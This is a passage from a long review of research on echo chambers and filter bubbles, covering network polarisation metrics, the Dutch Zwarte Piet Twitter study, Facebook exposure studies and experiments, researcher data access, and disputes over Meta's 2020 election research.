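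All the single-number measures can hide differences between the camps. Karimi and Oliveira describe a minority that strongly prefers its own members and a majority that prefers the minority just as strongly. The two tendencies cancel out and assortativity is 0, with or without the correction for size. Coleman's index would show the difference because it scores the camps separately.

### Comparing a score with chance

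A high score may mean very little when an algorithm has chosen the camps. Salloum and colleagues tested eight scores, including the E-I index, the AEI and modularity, on 203 Twitter retweet networks, which averaged about 4,000 users with three links each. None of the eight reliably gave zero for random networks as sparse as the real ones. When people have so few links, the METIS algorithm can nearly always find a split that, by chance, few links cross.

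To see how much of each score was due to chance, they shuffled every network so that users kept the same number of links but had random partners, then ran METIS again and recalculated. Their example was random walk controversy, a score based on a simulated reader who starts at a random user and follows links until reaching one of the best-connected accounts. The score is the probability that readers from both sides finish on the side where they started, minus the probability that both finish on the opposite side. For #leadersdebate, about a debate before the 2015 British election, the score was 0.57, and 0.27 after shuffling, so roughly half of the apparent division came from the size of the network and the number of links each user had. For #translaw, from the 2019 Finnish election, it was 0.68, and 0.74 after shuffling, so the Finnish network was less divided than a random network with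 the same number of links per user, despite its higher raw score.

Salloum and colleagues recommended subtracting the average score of the shuffled networks from the original network's score. To test this, they compared the scores with human labels of 203 networks as polarised or not. They had labelled 183 of these themselves after reading samples of the tweets. The subtraction made each score between 38 and 220 per cent better at distinguishing polarised networks from the others. After the subtraction, the choice of formula made little difference, and the two simplest of the eight, the E-I index and AEI, were among the best.

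Size and number of links alone accounted for much of the AEI of the 203 networks, most of which came from the same data as the earlier Finnish study by Chen and colleagues. This weakens that study's findings, which included AEI scores of about 0.83 for the most common hashtags that would otherwise suggest extreme division. Bassolas and colleagues later checked for this problem in their climate tweets by comparing each of four topics with 100 shuffled versions, and some separation remained on all four.

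### The Dutch argument over Zwarte Piet

Chance splits are less of a problem if the researcher assigns people to camps by reading what they wrote. Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) did this in *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, a study of a fierce Dutch dispute over Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete, the helper of Sinterklaas, a figure rather like Santa Claus. White people traditionally play Piet in blackface. Opponents see the character as a legacy of colonialism and racism, while supporters see any attempt to change him as an attack on a Dutch tradition.

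Keuchenius and colleagues collected about 430,000 Dutch tweets about Zwarte Piet from December 2017 to May 2019 (their methods section gives 418,421). They labelled a sample by hand and trained software to classify the rest, which gave them 23,581 supporters and 14,353 opponents. They left out another 23,637 users, 38 per cent of the total, whose position was unclear. Most of those had posted or retweeted only once.

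Keuchenius and colleagues then built three networks from the remaining users. One linked people who had retweeted each other, and another linked people who had mentioned each other. The third was a signed network, with each link marked friendly or hostile. They counted every retweet as friendly. For mentions, they labelled a random sample of 6,056 by hand, by whether the writer agreed or disagreed with the person mentioned, and trained a second classifier on the sample.

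Over 17 months of the dispute, 76.1 per cent of the retweet links joined two supporters, 20.4 per cent joined two opponents and only 3.5 per cent crossed the divide. Over the same period, 64.5 per cent of the mention links crossed it. The E-I index is therefore 0.035 − 0.965 = −0.93 for retweets and 0.645 − 0.355 = +0.29 for mentions.

If each camp gets half of the ends of the crossing links, supporters account for 77.85 per cent of all retweet link ends and opponents for 22.15 per cent. Under random mixing, the share of crossing links would then be 2 × 0.7785 × 0.2215, or about 34 per cent, ten times the actual figure. A baseline that uses the number of people in each camp, and ignores that supporters retweeted more, gives about 47 per cent. The other measures also indicate strong separation. Assortativity is about 0.90 and the AEI about 0.92. Modularity is only 0.31, but the maximum for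 camps this uneven is 0.34.

Mentions crossed between the camps more often than chance would predict. If links have no direction and two camps mix at random, at most 50 per cent of links cross between them, whatever the camps' sizes. Some of the excess may arise because supporters posted far more and a few well-known opponents attracted much of the abuse. A baseline that accounted for who sent and received each mention would probably be higher than 50 per cent.

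Community detection showed the same contrast between the two networks. The retweet network split into two groups, one with 94 per cent supporters and the other with 95 per cent opponents, while 99.6 per cent of users in the mention network fell into a single group.

In the signed network, 81.6 per cent of links between the camps were hostile and 96.6 per cent of links within camps were friendly. Keuchenius and colleagues argue that researchers who use retweets find echo chambers because they leave out hostile contact, while those who use mentions find open discussion because they count insults as conversation. They conclude that echo chambers consist of solidarity within a group and conflict with outsiders, and that isolation from other views plays little part.

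### Conflict or isolation

The figure of 81.6 per cent probably overstates the hostility. People who labelled the same mentions often disagreed about whether they were friendly (their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The software was trained on those labels and was moderately accurate, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.67. It also received the predicted camps of both users, so it could have learned that mentions between camps are usually hostile and marked unclear ones as hostile for that reason. This would make the result partly circular.

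The percentage also covers only links that were clearly friendly or hostile. Keuchenius and colleagues dropped more than a third of the mention links because they couldn't tell which they were. Their totals imply that about 74,000 mention links crossed between the camps, and they found 34,884 hostile links in total, so at most 47 per cent of the crossing mentions were clearly hostile. That is close to an earlier result they cite from Gruzd and Roy, who hand-labelled tweets between supporters of different Canadian parties and found that roughly half were hostile.

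The finding that users are friendly within camps also depends on counting every retweet as friendly. About 80 per cent of the friendly links in the signed network came only from retweets. The analysis of vaccination tweets suggests that some retweets are critical, though probably not enough to reverse the finding.

Even with these reductions, the study is good evidence that a mention should not count as a friendly exchange of views, and it shows that the two sides knew about each other. Some people they argued about did not appear in the retweet network. Jesse Klaver, a politician who opposed Zwarte Piet, received more than 1,400 mentions but was missing because nobody in the data had retweeted him on the subject and he had retweeted nobody.

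The claim that conflict defines echo chambers is harder to accept. Only 52 per cent of the users in the signed network appeared in the mention network, so almost half took part in the dispute only by retweeting or being retweeted. Only a third of supporters and 18 per cent of opponents had at least one hostile outgoing link. The typical participant reposted their own side and attacked nobody. They may have read others' attacks, but neither network would record that. For these users, the main finding is still that a small share of retweets crossed between the camps. This is a kind of isolation, although it concerns endorsement and does not measure exposure.

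Hostility is also common between groups that are not usually called echo chambers, such as supporters of rival football clubs. The Dutch result fits Nguyen's account, in which echo chambers survive contact with outsiders. But it does not show that the two sides distrusted each other, since a person can insult an opponent and still believe some of what they say.

Keuchenius and colleagues also propose that conflict with outsiders strengthens solidarity within a group, and that this solidarity leads to more conflict. They found conflict and solidarity together, but they combined 17 months of tweets into one network, so they could not show that either increased the other. Testing the idea would require following the same users over time to see whether those who were attacked then became more loyal to their own side.

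Zwarte Piet is a national dispute about race and tradition with two clear sides, but even there the sides were not equally active. Supporters posted 14.7 tweets each on average and opponents 5.7, and a small group of very active supporters sent much of the abuse. In the climate tweets that Bassolas and colleagues studied, communities rarely retweeted each other but often mentioned each other, frequently with hostility. This pattern of few retweets and many mentions appeared, for example, in the discussion of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, between a community of climate scientists and one that included a prominent opponent of the climate movement. Climate change is also an old and bitter dispute, so these two cases do not show that milder disputes look the same. Neither case concerns AI, where people divide into several camps.

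### Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab

In *Echo Chambers on Social Media*, Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2020) compared how far Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a platform similar to Twitter that attracted the American far right, separate their users. They looked for both opinions on a topic that cluster at opposite ends and users who mostly interact with people of similar opinions. The preprint covers about a million users and more than a billion posts and interactions. The published version, *The echo chamber effect on social media* (2021), refers to more than 100 million items.

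They gave each user a leaning between −1 and +1. On Twitter, Reddit and Gab, this was the average political position of the news outlets the user linked to, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. On Facebook, it was the average position of the pages whose posts the user liked, such as pages for or against vaccination. They then compared each user's leaning with the average leaning of the people that user was connected to.

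On Facebook and Twitter, users formed two groups with opposite leanings, and members of each were mostly linked to others who shared their leaning. Reddit and Gab each had only one group, which leaned left on Reddit and right on Gab. The researchers also simulated a message spreading through each network like an infection and recorded the average leaning of the people it reached. These people leaned the same way as the person who started the message on Facebook and Twitter, but that person's leaning made no difference on Reddit and Gab. A separate comparison of news readers on Facebook and Reddit showed the same pattern.

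Cinelli and colleagues suggested that feed algorithms which respond to users' preferences may encourage echo chambers, but their data cannot show this because they did not observe what the algorithms showed users. They also defined links differently across platforms. Two users were linked if one followed the other on Twitter, if one replied to the other on Reddit, or if both commented on the same post on Facebook or Gab. Facebook came out as very divided even though two people who insulted each other under a post would be linked. For vaccines, the choice of pages may help explain this. The researchers chose 145 pages in favour and 98 against, then measured users' leanings by which pages they liked and their links by which pages' posts they commented on. Someone who visited only pages against vaccination would therefore score as separated on both measures.

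The Reddit result also follows largely from the choice of data. Each dataset came from a single subreddit, such as r/politics or r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Members of a subreddit devoted to one side are bound to form one group. Cinelli and colleagues do not count this as an echo chamber because their definition requires an opposing camp in the same network, but r/The_Donald would be an obvious candidate under looser definitions. The researchers could assign a leaning to only 15 per cent of the users in r/politics and 13 per cent of those on Gab. Their results are good evidence that the people who commented in those subreddits did not divide into two opposing camps there, but much weaker evidence about Reddit as a whole, where the division may run between subreddits.

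### Twelve metrics on Twitter and Reddit

Impiccichè and Viviani (2025), in *Comparing Echo Chamber Detection Metrics*, applied the same 12 metrics to six datasets from Twitter and four from Reddit. Seven metrics used only the network, three used only the sentiment of the text (whether its wording was positive or negative), and two used both. Five of the Twitter datasets were retweet networks that earlier researchers had labelled as controversial or not, so the results could be checked against those labels.

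The network metrics mostly passed this check. Random walk controversy was 0.85 for #gunsense, 0.88 for #beefban and 0.82 for #ukraine, the three controversial hashtags. It was 0.63 for #ultralive and 0.38 for #nationalkissingday, which were not controversial. The scores separate the two groups, but 0.63 is high for an uncontroversial topic, and Impiccichè and Viviani did not subtract a shuffled baseline.

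The same metrics barely worked on Reddit. The researchers linked users who had replied to each other in subreddits about guns, politics, discrimination and vaccines, which are all contentious topics. Random walk controversy ranged from 0.11 to 0.21, lower than for #nationalkissingday. For vaccines, it was 0.65 in a Twitter mention network but 0.11 in the Reddit comment network. Impiccichè and Viviani explain that people on Reddit often reply to challenge each other, so the network has many links between opponents. Keuchenius and colleagues found the same problem with mentions, although the vaccine mentions on Twitter still scored fairly high on some metrics.

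Impiccichè and Viviani then gave extra weight to links between users who wrote about similar topics with similar sentiment. The scores on Reddit rose. Random walk controversy went from 0.14 to 0.60 for the political subreddits, but only from 0.11 to 0.13 for vaccines. Some increase was likely whatever the users thought, because METIS avoids cutting heavy links, so it tends to put similar writers in the same group.

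The two metrics that combined text with links gave high scores on Reddit as well as Twitter, and Impiccichè and Viviani regard them as the most promising. One of them, based on how similar users' writing is, gave scores between 0.75 and 0.79 for all five datasets that included text, all of which were about contentious subjects. The researchers could not run the combined metrics on the two datasets about harmless topics because those had no text. The metric might therefore be detecting echo chambers in all five datasets, or it might give a high score to any discussion. Running it on a subreddit about gardening would help to settle which.

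## What people see, read and endorse

Maps of reposts or replies include only people who responded publicly. Most people who see a post leave no public trace, so these maps cannot show how widely it was seen.

Suppose Tomas shares an article defending machine translation with his 400 followers, 160 of whom are critics of AI. The post appears on the screens of 100 followers, including 36 critics. Twelve people open the article, four of them critics. Five people like the post, none of them critics. A researcher who could see only the likes might conclude that the article had circulated among enthusiasts, even though a third of its readers were critics.

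The 400 followers are the post's potential audience. The 100 who had it on their screens were exposed to it, the 12 who opened it gave it attention, and the five who liked it engaged with it. Users' choices about whom to follow determine the potential audience. The feed algorithm and the time each person spends scrolling determine who is exposed, and readers then choose whether to open or like the post. People sometimes like an article they haven't opened, to please a friend or show support for a cause, so a like doesn't prove attention.

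Researchers have often used likes as a proxy for what people see and read, partly because likes are easier to collect. *Selective Exposure shapes the Facebook News Diet* (2019) treats the concentration of a user's likes on a few pages as a sign of selective exposure. *Decoding Political Polarization in Social Media Interactions* (2024) draws similar inferences from interactions between about 170 million Facebook users and 47 million posts by news organisations. Those users may have read many posts that they never liked.

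### Following news links through Facebook

Only the platform has records of which posts each user saw, so the best evidence about exposure comes from researchers with access to internal records. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) studied 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics in their profiles. Facebook employed the researchers and paid for the work. They used software to separate "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, from sport and entertainment, and kept 226,000 hard news links. They scored each link by the average politics of the people who shared it, and called it cross-cutting if it leaned toward the opposite political side from the reader.

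Over six months from July 2014, friends shared these links with the users about 3.8 billion times. About 903 million of those shares appeared in a feed, and 59 million led to a click. The table shows the proportion that was cross-cutting at each stage.

| Hard news links | Cross-cutting share, liberals | Cross-cutting share, conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
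| Shown in the user's feed | about 23% | about 34% |
| Clicked on by the user | about 21% | about 30% |

Bakshy and colleagues reported the first two rows. The other two are calculated from their estimates of how likely people were to see and click cross-cutting links compared with like-minded ones. For liberals, a cross-cutting link was 8 per cent less likely to appear in the feed and 6 per cent less likely to be clicked. For conservatives, the figures were 5 and 17 per cent.

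For liberals, nearly all of the narrowing came from who their friends were. For conservatives, friends and their own clicks mattered about equally. The feed algorithm reduced exposure to opposing views by only about one percentage point for each group. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individuals' choices limited this exposure more than algorithms did.

That conclusion needs some qualification. Few Facebook users state their politics in their profiles, and those who do may be unusual. People can also read an article's summary in their feed without clicking on it. Solomon Messing later acknowledged in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that Facebook recommends friends as well as ordering posts, so an algorithm may have helped shape the friendships that the study attributed to users' choices.

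González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, examined the same stages with aggregated data for 208 million American users around the 2020 election. They tracked 640,000 political news stories from 35,000 websites, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. They used estimates of each user's politics, so they did not have to rely on users who declare theirs.

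Their segregation index measures how much liberals and conservatives differ in what they see. It is the average conservative share of the audience for the sites that conservatives see, minus the same average for the sites that liberals see. If those averages were 70 and 35 per cent, the index would be 0.35, which is about what the researchers found for the websites that appeared in users' feeds. A score of 0 means that both sides see the same sites, and 1 means that they have none in common.

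González-Bailón and colleagues reported that segregation was high and rose from the news users could have seen to the news they saw, and again to the news they engaged with. They counted clicks as engagement along with likes, comments and reshares, so the last stage mixes reading with endorsement.

Messing objected that the increase depends on counting by website. Liberals and conservatives may both share *New York Times* articles but choose different columnists, so counting by website makes them appear to read the same thing even when they have no stories in common. Segregation is much higher overall when counted by story, but Messing pointed out that on average it is no higher after the algorithm ranks the feed than before. It rises slightly for stories that friends and Pages post, and falls for stories in Groups.

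Messing is a former Facebook employee and a co-author of the earlier study, but González-Bailón and colleagues also warn that counting by website understates segregation. They note that the difference between potential and engaged audiences appears only when counting by website. For individual stories, then, most of the segregation already exists in what friends, Pages and Groups post. Pages and Groups were considerably more segregated than friends, probably because people choose them for their content and keep friends for other reasons.

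### Reading without endorsing

Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, measured reading and liking separately without a platform's help. They built an imitation social network that showed participants in Britain real posts by candidates in the 2024 general election, and participants in the United States real posts by senators. A language model labelled the posts from very left to very right, and the researchers kept only those on which most of the human and machine labels agreed. The British feed had 100 posts and the American feed 120, with equal numbers of very left, somewhat left, somewhat right and very right posts.

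The network cut off each post after about 100 characters and offered a "Read more" button. Clicking it counted as attention, and clicking "Like" or "Share" counted as engagement. Participants had two minutes to scroll and do as they pleased. Each person saw the posts in a different random order, with random like and share counts. Afterwards, participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right).

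The British study had 2,678 respondents and the three American studies had 856, 586 and 352. The sample of 352 was recruited to match the American population by age, sex and party.

For each action, the researchers estimated a gradient, which measures how strongly a person's politics predicts which side's posts they act on. A gradient of 0 means that people on the left and right act on the same posts. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the gradient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of acting on a right-wing post rather than a left-wing one increase when a person is one standard deviation further to the right.

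| Study | Read more | Like | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| United States, representative sample | 0.20 | 1.14 | 1.28 |
| All four studies combined | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The combined odds ratios are about 1.08 for reading and 1.9 for liking or sharing. If a person of average politics reads and likes equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing posts, these ratios imply that someone one standard deviation further right would read roughly 52 right-wing posts for every 48 left-wing ones, but would like 65 for every 35. In the representative American sample, the splits would be about 55 to 45 for reading and 76 to 24 for liking.

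The gradient was steeper for likes and shares than for reading in all four studies, with a combined gap of about 0.55 to 0.63. People had a small preference for reading posts from their own side, although the researchers had predicted that politics would make no difference to what people read. The results did support the claim that likes exaggerate this preference. The gap remained in simulations where about 40 per cent of the posts had the wrong political label.

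The design has several weaknesses. Participants had two minutes for 100 or more posts, about a second each, so they cannot have looked at them all. Barrie and colleagues did not record which posts reached the screen, so they measured attention and engagement but not exposure. Random ordering should stop this from favouring either side. Participants may also have struggled to tell which side a post came from before expanding it. On a real platform, the account's name and picture often show this, and people might then skip more of their opponents' posts. Barrie and colleagues accept that the gap could be smaller there.

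The setting was also artificial because every post was political and nobody's friends could see what they liked. Only people who clicked on something contributed to the main estimates, which left 236 people in the representative American sample. The posts were not about AI, and a dispute about image generators may not work like one between political parties.

Barrie and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Sülflow, Schäfer and Winter, which similarly found that people's politics was a better predictor of what they engaged with than of what they looked at. But Barrie and colleagues also cite experiments in which people chose to read news that suited their views, especially when the slant was obvious.

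Unlike the feed in this study, most people's feeds aren't balanced. An illustrator whose feed contains mostly posts hostile to image generators will read mostly hostile posts, even if they open favourable and hostile ones at the same rate.

### All the news a person uses

Facebook is only one source of news. The Reuters Institute's research review *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* (2022) argues that data from a single platform cannot show that anyone is in an echo chamber. A person might follow only partisans on Twitter but watch the BBC every evening. Researchers have to measure all the news sources a person uses, either by asking them or by getting their permission to track the websites they visit.

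Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, analysed the browsing histories of 50,000 people in the United States who regularly read news online. Articles that people reached through social networks and search engines were associated with a greater political distance between readers, but also with more exposure to the side each reader liked less.

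Both results can be true at once. Suppose two people read the same centrist newspaper. On social media, one also finds eight left-wing articles and two right-wing ones, and the other finds the reverse. Their reading is now further apart, but each has seen two articles from the other side that they would have missed. Flaxman and colleagues considered both effects modest, because people did most of their online news reading by going straight to the home pages of their favourite outlets, which were typically mainstream.

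The political scientist Andrew Guess reached a similar conclusion from tracking data for 2015 and 2016. Nieman Lab's *Republicans and Democrats read a lot of the same news* (2020) reported this overlap and added that most people don't read much about politics. The exception is a small group of partisans who account for a disproportionate amount of the traffic to slanted websites, according to Guess's paper *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (2021).

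*How Many People Live in Politically Partisan Online News Echo Chambers* (Fletcher, Robertson and Nielsen, 2021) used survey data from seven countries to count people who used only news outlets that leaned the same way. About 5 per cent of internet news users did so, and the United States was the only country above 10 per cent. In every country, more people used no online news at all. The Reuters Institute puts the British figures at around 2 per cent in a left-leaning echo chamber and 5 per cent in a right-leaning one. Tracking data from the 2019 British election gave estimates of 2 per cent among Labour voters and 4 per cent among Conservatives.

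The institute also cites Dubois and Blank (2018), who surveyed British internet users. About 10 per cent said they almost never saw political content on social media that they disagreed with. People who were interested in politics or used many kinds of media were less likely to be in an echo chamber.

Fletcher and colleagues use a strict test, much like Bruns's, because regular use of even one mixed outlet excludes someone from the count. The low figures are good evidence against the idea that large numbers of people never encounter other views, but weaker evidence about how lopsided the rest of their reading is.

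It is harder to say what these findings imply for AI, because the researchers classified news outlets as left or right, which reveals little about how an outlet covers AI. Someone could read newspapers from both sides and find the same opinion of chatbots in all of them. The Reuters Institute found very little research on echo chambers in discussion of scientific subjects. American researchers studying genetically modified food, nanotechnology, stem cells and fracking found that the preference for like-minded information was less clear than in party politics, and that people sometimes sought out opposing views.

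### What surveys and tracking software miss

Both methods produce errors, and those in surveys can go in either direction. Some respondents exaggerate the variety of their reading, but Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues suggest in *Media Measurement Matters* that partisans may also overstate their loyalty to their own side's media to express their identity. A conservative might name Fox News as their favourite source but rarely visit its website.

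In a study with 3,513 participants, Wittenberg and colleagues compared stated media preferences with web-tracking records for the same American adults. The two measures led to different conclusions about which people partisan media could persuade. The researchers also note that surveys usually offer a short list of outlets and don't ask how much people use each one.

General questions about social media also leave respondents to decide what counts as a mix of views. In Verasight's *Social media feeds often include a mix of viewpoints*, a survey of 1,000 American adults in April 2024, 66 per cent said they saw both like-minded and opposing content, and 28 per cent said what they saw was somewhat or mostly like-minded. Someone who sees four like-minded posts for every opposing one could honestly give the first answer.

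Tracking software does not rely on people's memory, but it misses television and print and cannot easily record what people see inside apps such as Facebook. *On partisan "Echo Chambers"* describes a University of Pennsylvania project that covers desktop computers but not phones. People who agree to install the software may also differ from those who refuse.

Researchers who track what people read also need a political score for each website. The University of Pennsylvania group uses a popular method that scores a site by the politics of the people who share its content on Twitter. A study of what people read can therefore depend on what a smaller, more partisan group chose to endorse. Messing's objection to counting by website applies here too, so these studies probably make people's news diets look more alike than they are.

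### The minority behind the average

An average can look balanced while some people are almost completely isolated. If 95 people get half of their news from each side and five get all of it from one side, the average share from a person's preferred side is only 52.5 per cent.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) analysed Facebook's records for American adults in the summer of 2020 and ran an experiment that changed some users' feeds. In the records, the median user got 50.4 per cent of what they saw from like-minded friends, Pages and Groups, 14.7 per cent from sources on the opposing side, and the rest from sources that were neither. Like-minded sources supplied more than three-quarters of the feed for 20.6 per cent of users and less than a quarter for another 23.1 per cent.

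About 231 million Americans used Facebook each month at the time, so 20.6 per cent represents more than 45 million people. That is far more than the few per cent who use only partisan news, but the two figures measure different things. Nyhan and colleagues classified sources, not posts, so holiday photographs from a like-minded cousin counted as like-minded content. Political content made up only 6.9 per cent of the median user's feed, so even a feed drawn entirely from like-minded people could contain very little political argument.

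The size of the minority also depends on how researchers define it. The Pennsylvania project lets readers count people who get at least 50 per cent or at least 75 per cent of their news from highly partisan sources, and choose a stricter or looser definition of "highly partisan". Guess estimated in an interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly that perhaps 10 per cent of social media users live in ideologically isolated bubbles.

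Those people may have influence out of proportion to their number. Reason (2018) quotes a review by Guess and colleagues which found that polarised media diets are much more common among the most politically active and knowledgeable people, a group that is "disproportionately visible online and in public life". Journalists and politicians belong to this group or spend time with it, which may explain why so many of them think echo chambers are widespread. If discussion of AI follows the same pattern, what the most frequent posters see will be a poor guide to what everyone else sees.

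### Who can get the data

Facebook's exposure figures exist because Facebook agreed to the research. In the 2020 election project, which produced both 2023 Facebook studies, outside academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta, Facebook's owner, could not block publication. However, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, Meta employees ran the analyses on the raw user data. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the research rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence.

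An earlier scheme, Social Science One, gave outsiders direct access to a dataset of links. It protected users with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the figures so that nobody can identify an individual. Messing, the scheme's technical lead from 2018 to 2020, says it produced little research, partly because differential privacy was not ready for such a complicated project.

Twitter data used to be easier to get. Approved academics could download up to 10 million tweets a month for free through its programming interface, which lets other software request data. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that it would end free access. That spring, it introduced a price of $100 a month for 10,000 tweets. At that rate, it would take more than three and a half years to collect 430,000 tweets, about the number used in the Dutch study of Zwarte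 Piet. Large-scale access reportedly started at $42,000 a month.

The free interface gave researchers records of posts, reposts and follows, which they later lost, but it never showed what had appeared in anyone's feed.

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X and Facebook. Part of it requires them to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and their like counts. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of access.

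Another part of the article covers data that is not public, and detailed rules for it took effect in October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. Under the rules, researchers can request individuals' histories of exposure and engagement, so an outsider could in principle repeat the Facebook studies on X without the company's invitation.

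The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to public debate and elections. A team studying arguments about AI would have to show that its project concerns one of these risks. Bluesky has far too few European users to fall under these rules. Anyone can download its posts, likes, reposts and follows, but there is no public record of which posts appeared on a user's screen.

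## What feed algorithms do to exposure and opinion

The filter-bubble claim is that personalisation narrows what people see and that this narrowing changes their opinions. Either part could be true without the other. Both are about cause, so testing them requires knowing what the same people would have seen and thought with a different feed. Facebook's records of what people saw in 2014 and 2020 cannot show that.

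Researchers test these claims mainly with randomised experiments and audits. In a randomised experiment, they randomly assign people to different feeds, so the groups start out alike on average and a later difference between them should come from the feed or from chance. In an audit, they set up automated accounts that each imitate a person with particular interests, and record what the platform shows them. Automated accounts have no opinions to change, so audits can only provide evidence about exposure.

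### Feeds without ranking

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from the 2020 election project with Meta. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random selection of consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed, while the others kept the usual algorithm.

The chronological feed greatly changed what people saw. People who had it spent much less time on both platforms, and more of what they saw was political or came from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Messing's *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* notes that, according to the supplementary material, people with the ranked feed saw less political content from like-minded sources than people with the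 chronological one. The chronological feed could raise both mixed and like-minded political exposure because it contained more politics overall. On Messing's reading, Facebook's algorithm was partly offsetting the one-sidedness of the accounts people had chosen, the reverse of what Pariser described.

After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or the other main attitudes measured. Iyer describes a companion experiment in which reshared posts increased the amount of political news in people's feeds but had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions.

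### Fewer posts from the same side

A chronological feed changes many things at once, so it is an imprecise test of the echo-chamber idea. Nyhan and colleagues tested one part of that idea, exposure to like-minded sources. Over the same three months, they demoted all posts from friends, Pages and Groups whose estimated politics matched the participant's, including non-political posts. They demoted these posts as strongly as they could without leaving some people with an almost empty feed. The final sample was 23,377 Facebook users.

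| Source of posts | Usual feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% (143 a day) | 36.2% (92 a day) |
| Opposing side | 20.7% (55 a day) | 27.9% (71 a day) |
| Neither | 25.6% (68 a day) | 35.9% (92 a day) |

Nyhan and colleagues reported the percentages and the daily counts for like-minded posts. The other counts can be calculated from the average totals of 267 posts a day in the usual feed and 255 in the altered one.

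The average participant therefore lost about 51 like-minded posts a day and gained only about 16 from the opposing side. If roughly 7 per cent of those 16 were political, as in the typical Facebook feed, the experiment added about one political post a day from the other side. Uncivil posts also fell from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of what people saw, and posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation fell from 0.76 to 0.55 per cent.

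Participants partly offset the change. They were more likely than the control group to click on, like or share a like-minded post when they saw one, and less likely to engage with a post from the opposing side. Their total engagement with like-minded sources still fell because they saw far fewer posts from those sources.

Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes covered by surveys after the election, while the feeds were still altered. These included affective polarisation, ideological extremity, ratings of the candidates and belief in false claims. The researchers were confident that no effect was larger than 0.12 standard deviations, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. If the typical spread of answers (the standard deviation) on a 100-point scale were 20 points, those figures would be 2.4 and 0.6 points. They also looked for effects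 in groups such as people with extreme views or very like-minded feeds, and none of the 272 estimates was significant.

The Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues is strong evidence that cutting like-minded content by a third for three months does little to Americans' political attitudes in an election season. It is weaker evidence that such content never had an effect. The researchers note that reducing like-minded content may not have the opposite effect of increasing it, which they chose not to test for ethical reasons. People who have heard an argument many times do not forget it when they see it less often. The researchers also note that politics is a small part of Facebook and that Facebook is a small part of most people's information.

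### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's news feed, intended to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The usual feed, which Guess and colleagues used as their comparison, therefore changed during the experiment, and their paper did not report this.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, tried to estimate how much the emergency changes mattered. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a different Meta dataset, on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent in a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argued that the emergency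 changes might explain a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent advantage. Readers unaware of those changes might conclude that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation.

If the changes caused the whole drop, and the drop applied equally to the content Guess and colleagues measured, a rough calculation suggests that the everyday algorithm would still have shown a smaller share of untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. The share would have been about 22 per cent lower, instead of 41 per cent, if the drop lasted throughout the experiment, and about 32 per cent lower if it began on election day, 3 November, and so affected 51 of the 91 days. However, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election misinformation could have hidden part of the changes' effect.

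The researchers on the Meta project stood by their process and results. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports their response that they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caveat is fair, but readers could not learn from it that the ranking system had changed partway through the study.

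Jackson helped write a leaked memo for the congressional committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The memo describes only 12 of the 63 measures. One demoted posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that they contained hate speech or incitement. Another demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, and Facebook ended it on 30 November. The company withdrew several others in December. Without dates and effects for the other 51 measures, outsiders cannot work out exactly what the comparison feed was.

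The dispute has since widened to include Meta's role in the research. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, rejected a claim that the academics had given industry partners control over variable coding. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argued that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers make their findings harder to replicate, and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

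The objection most weakens the findings about misinformation. It matters less for the experiment on like-minded sources, because both groups had ranked feeds and the changes should have affected both. Even so, the whole experiment took place while Meta was deliberately trying to keep Facebook calm.

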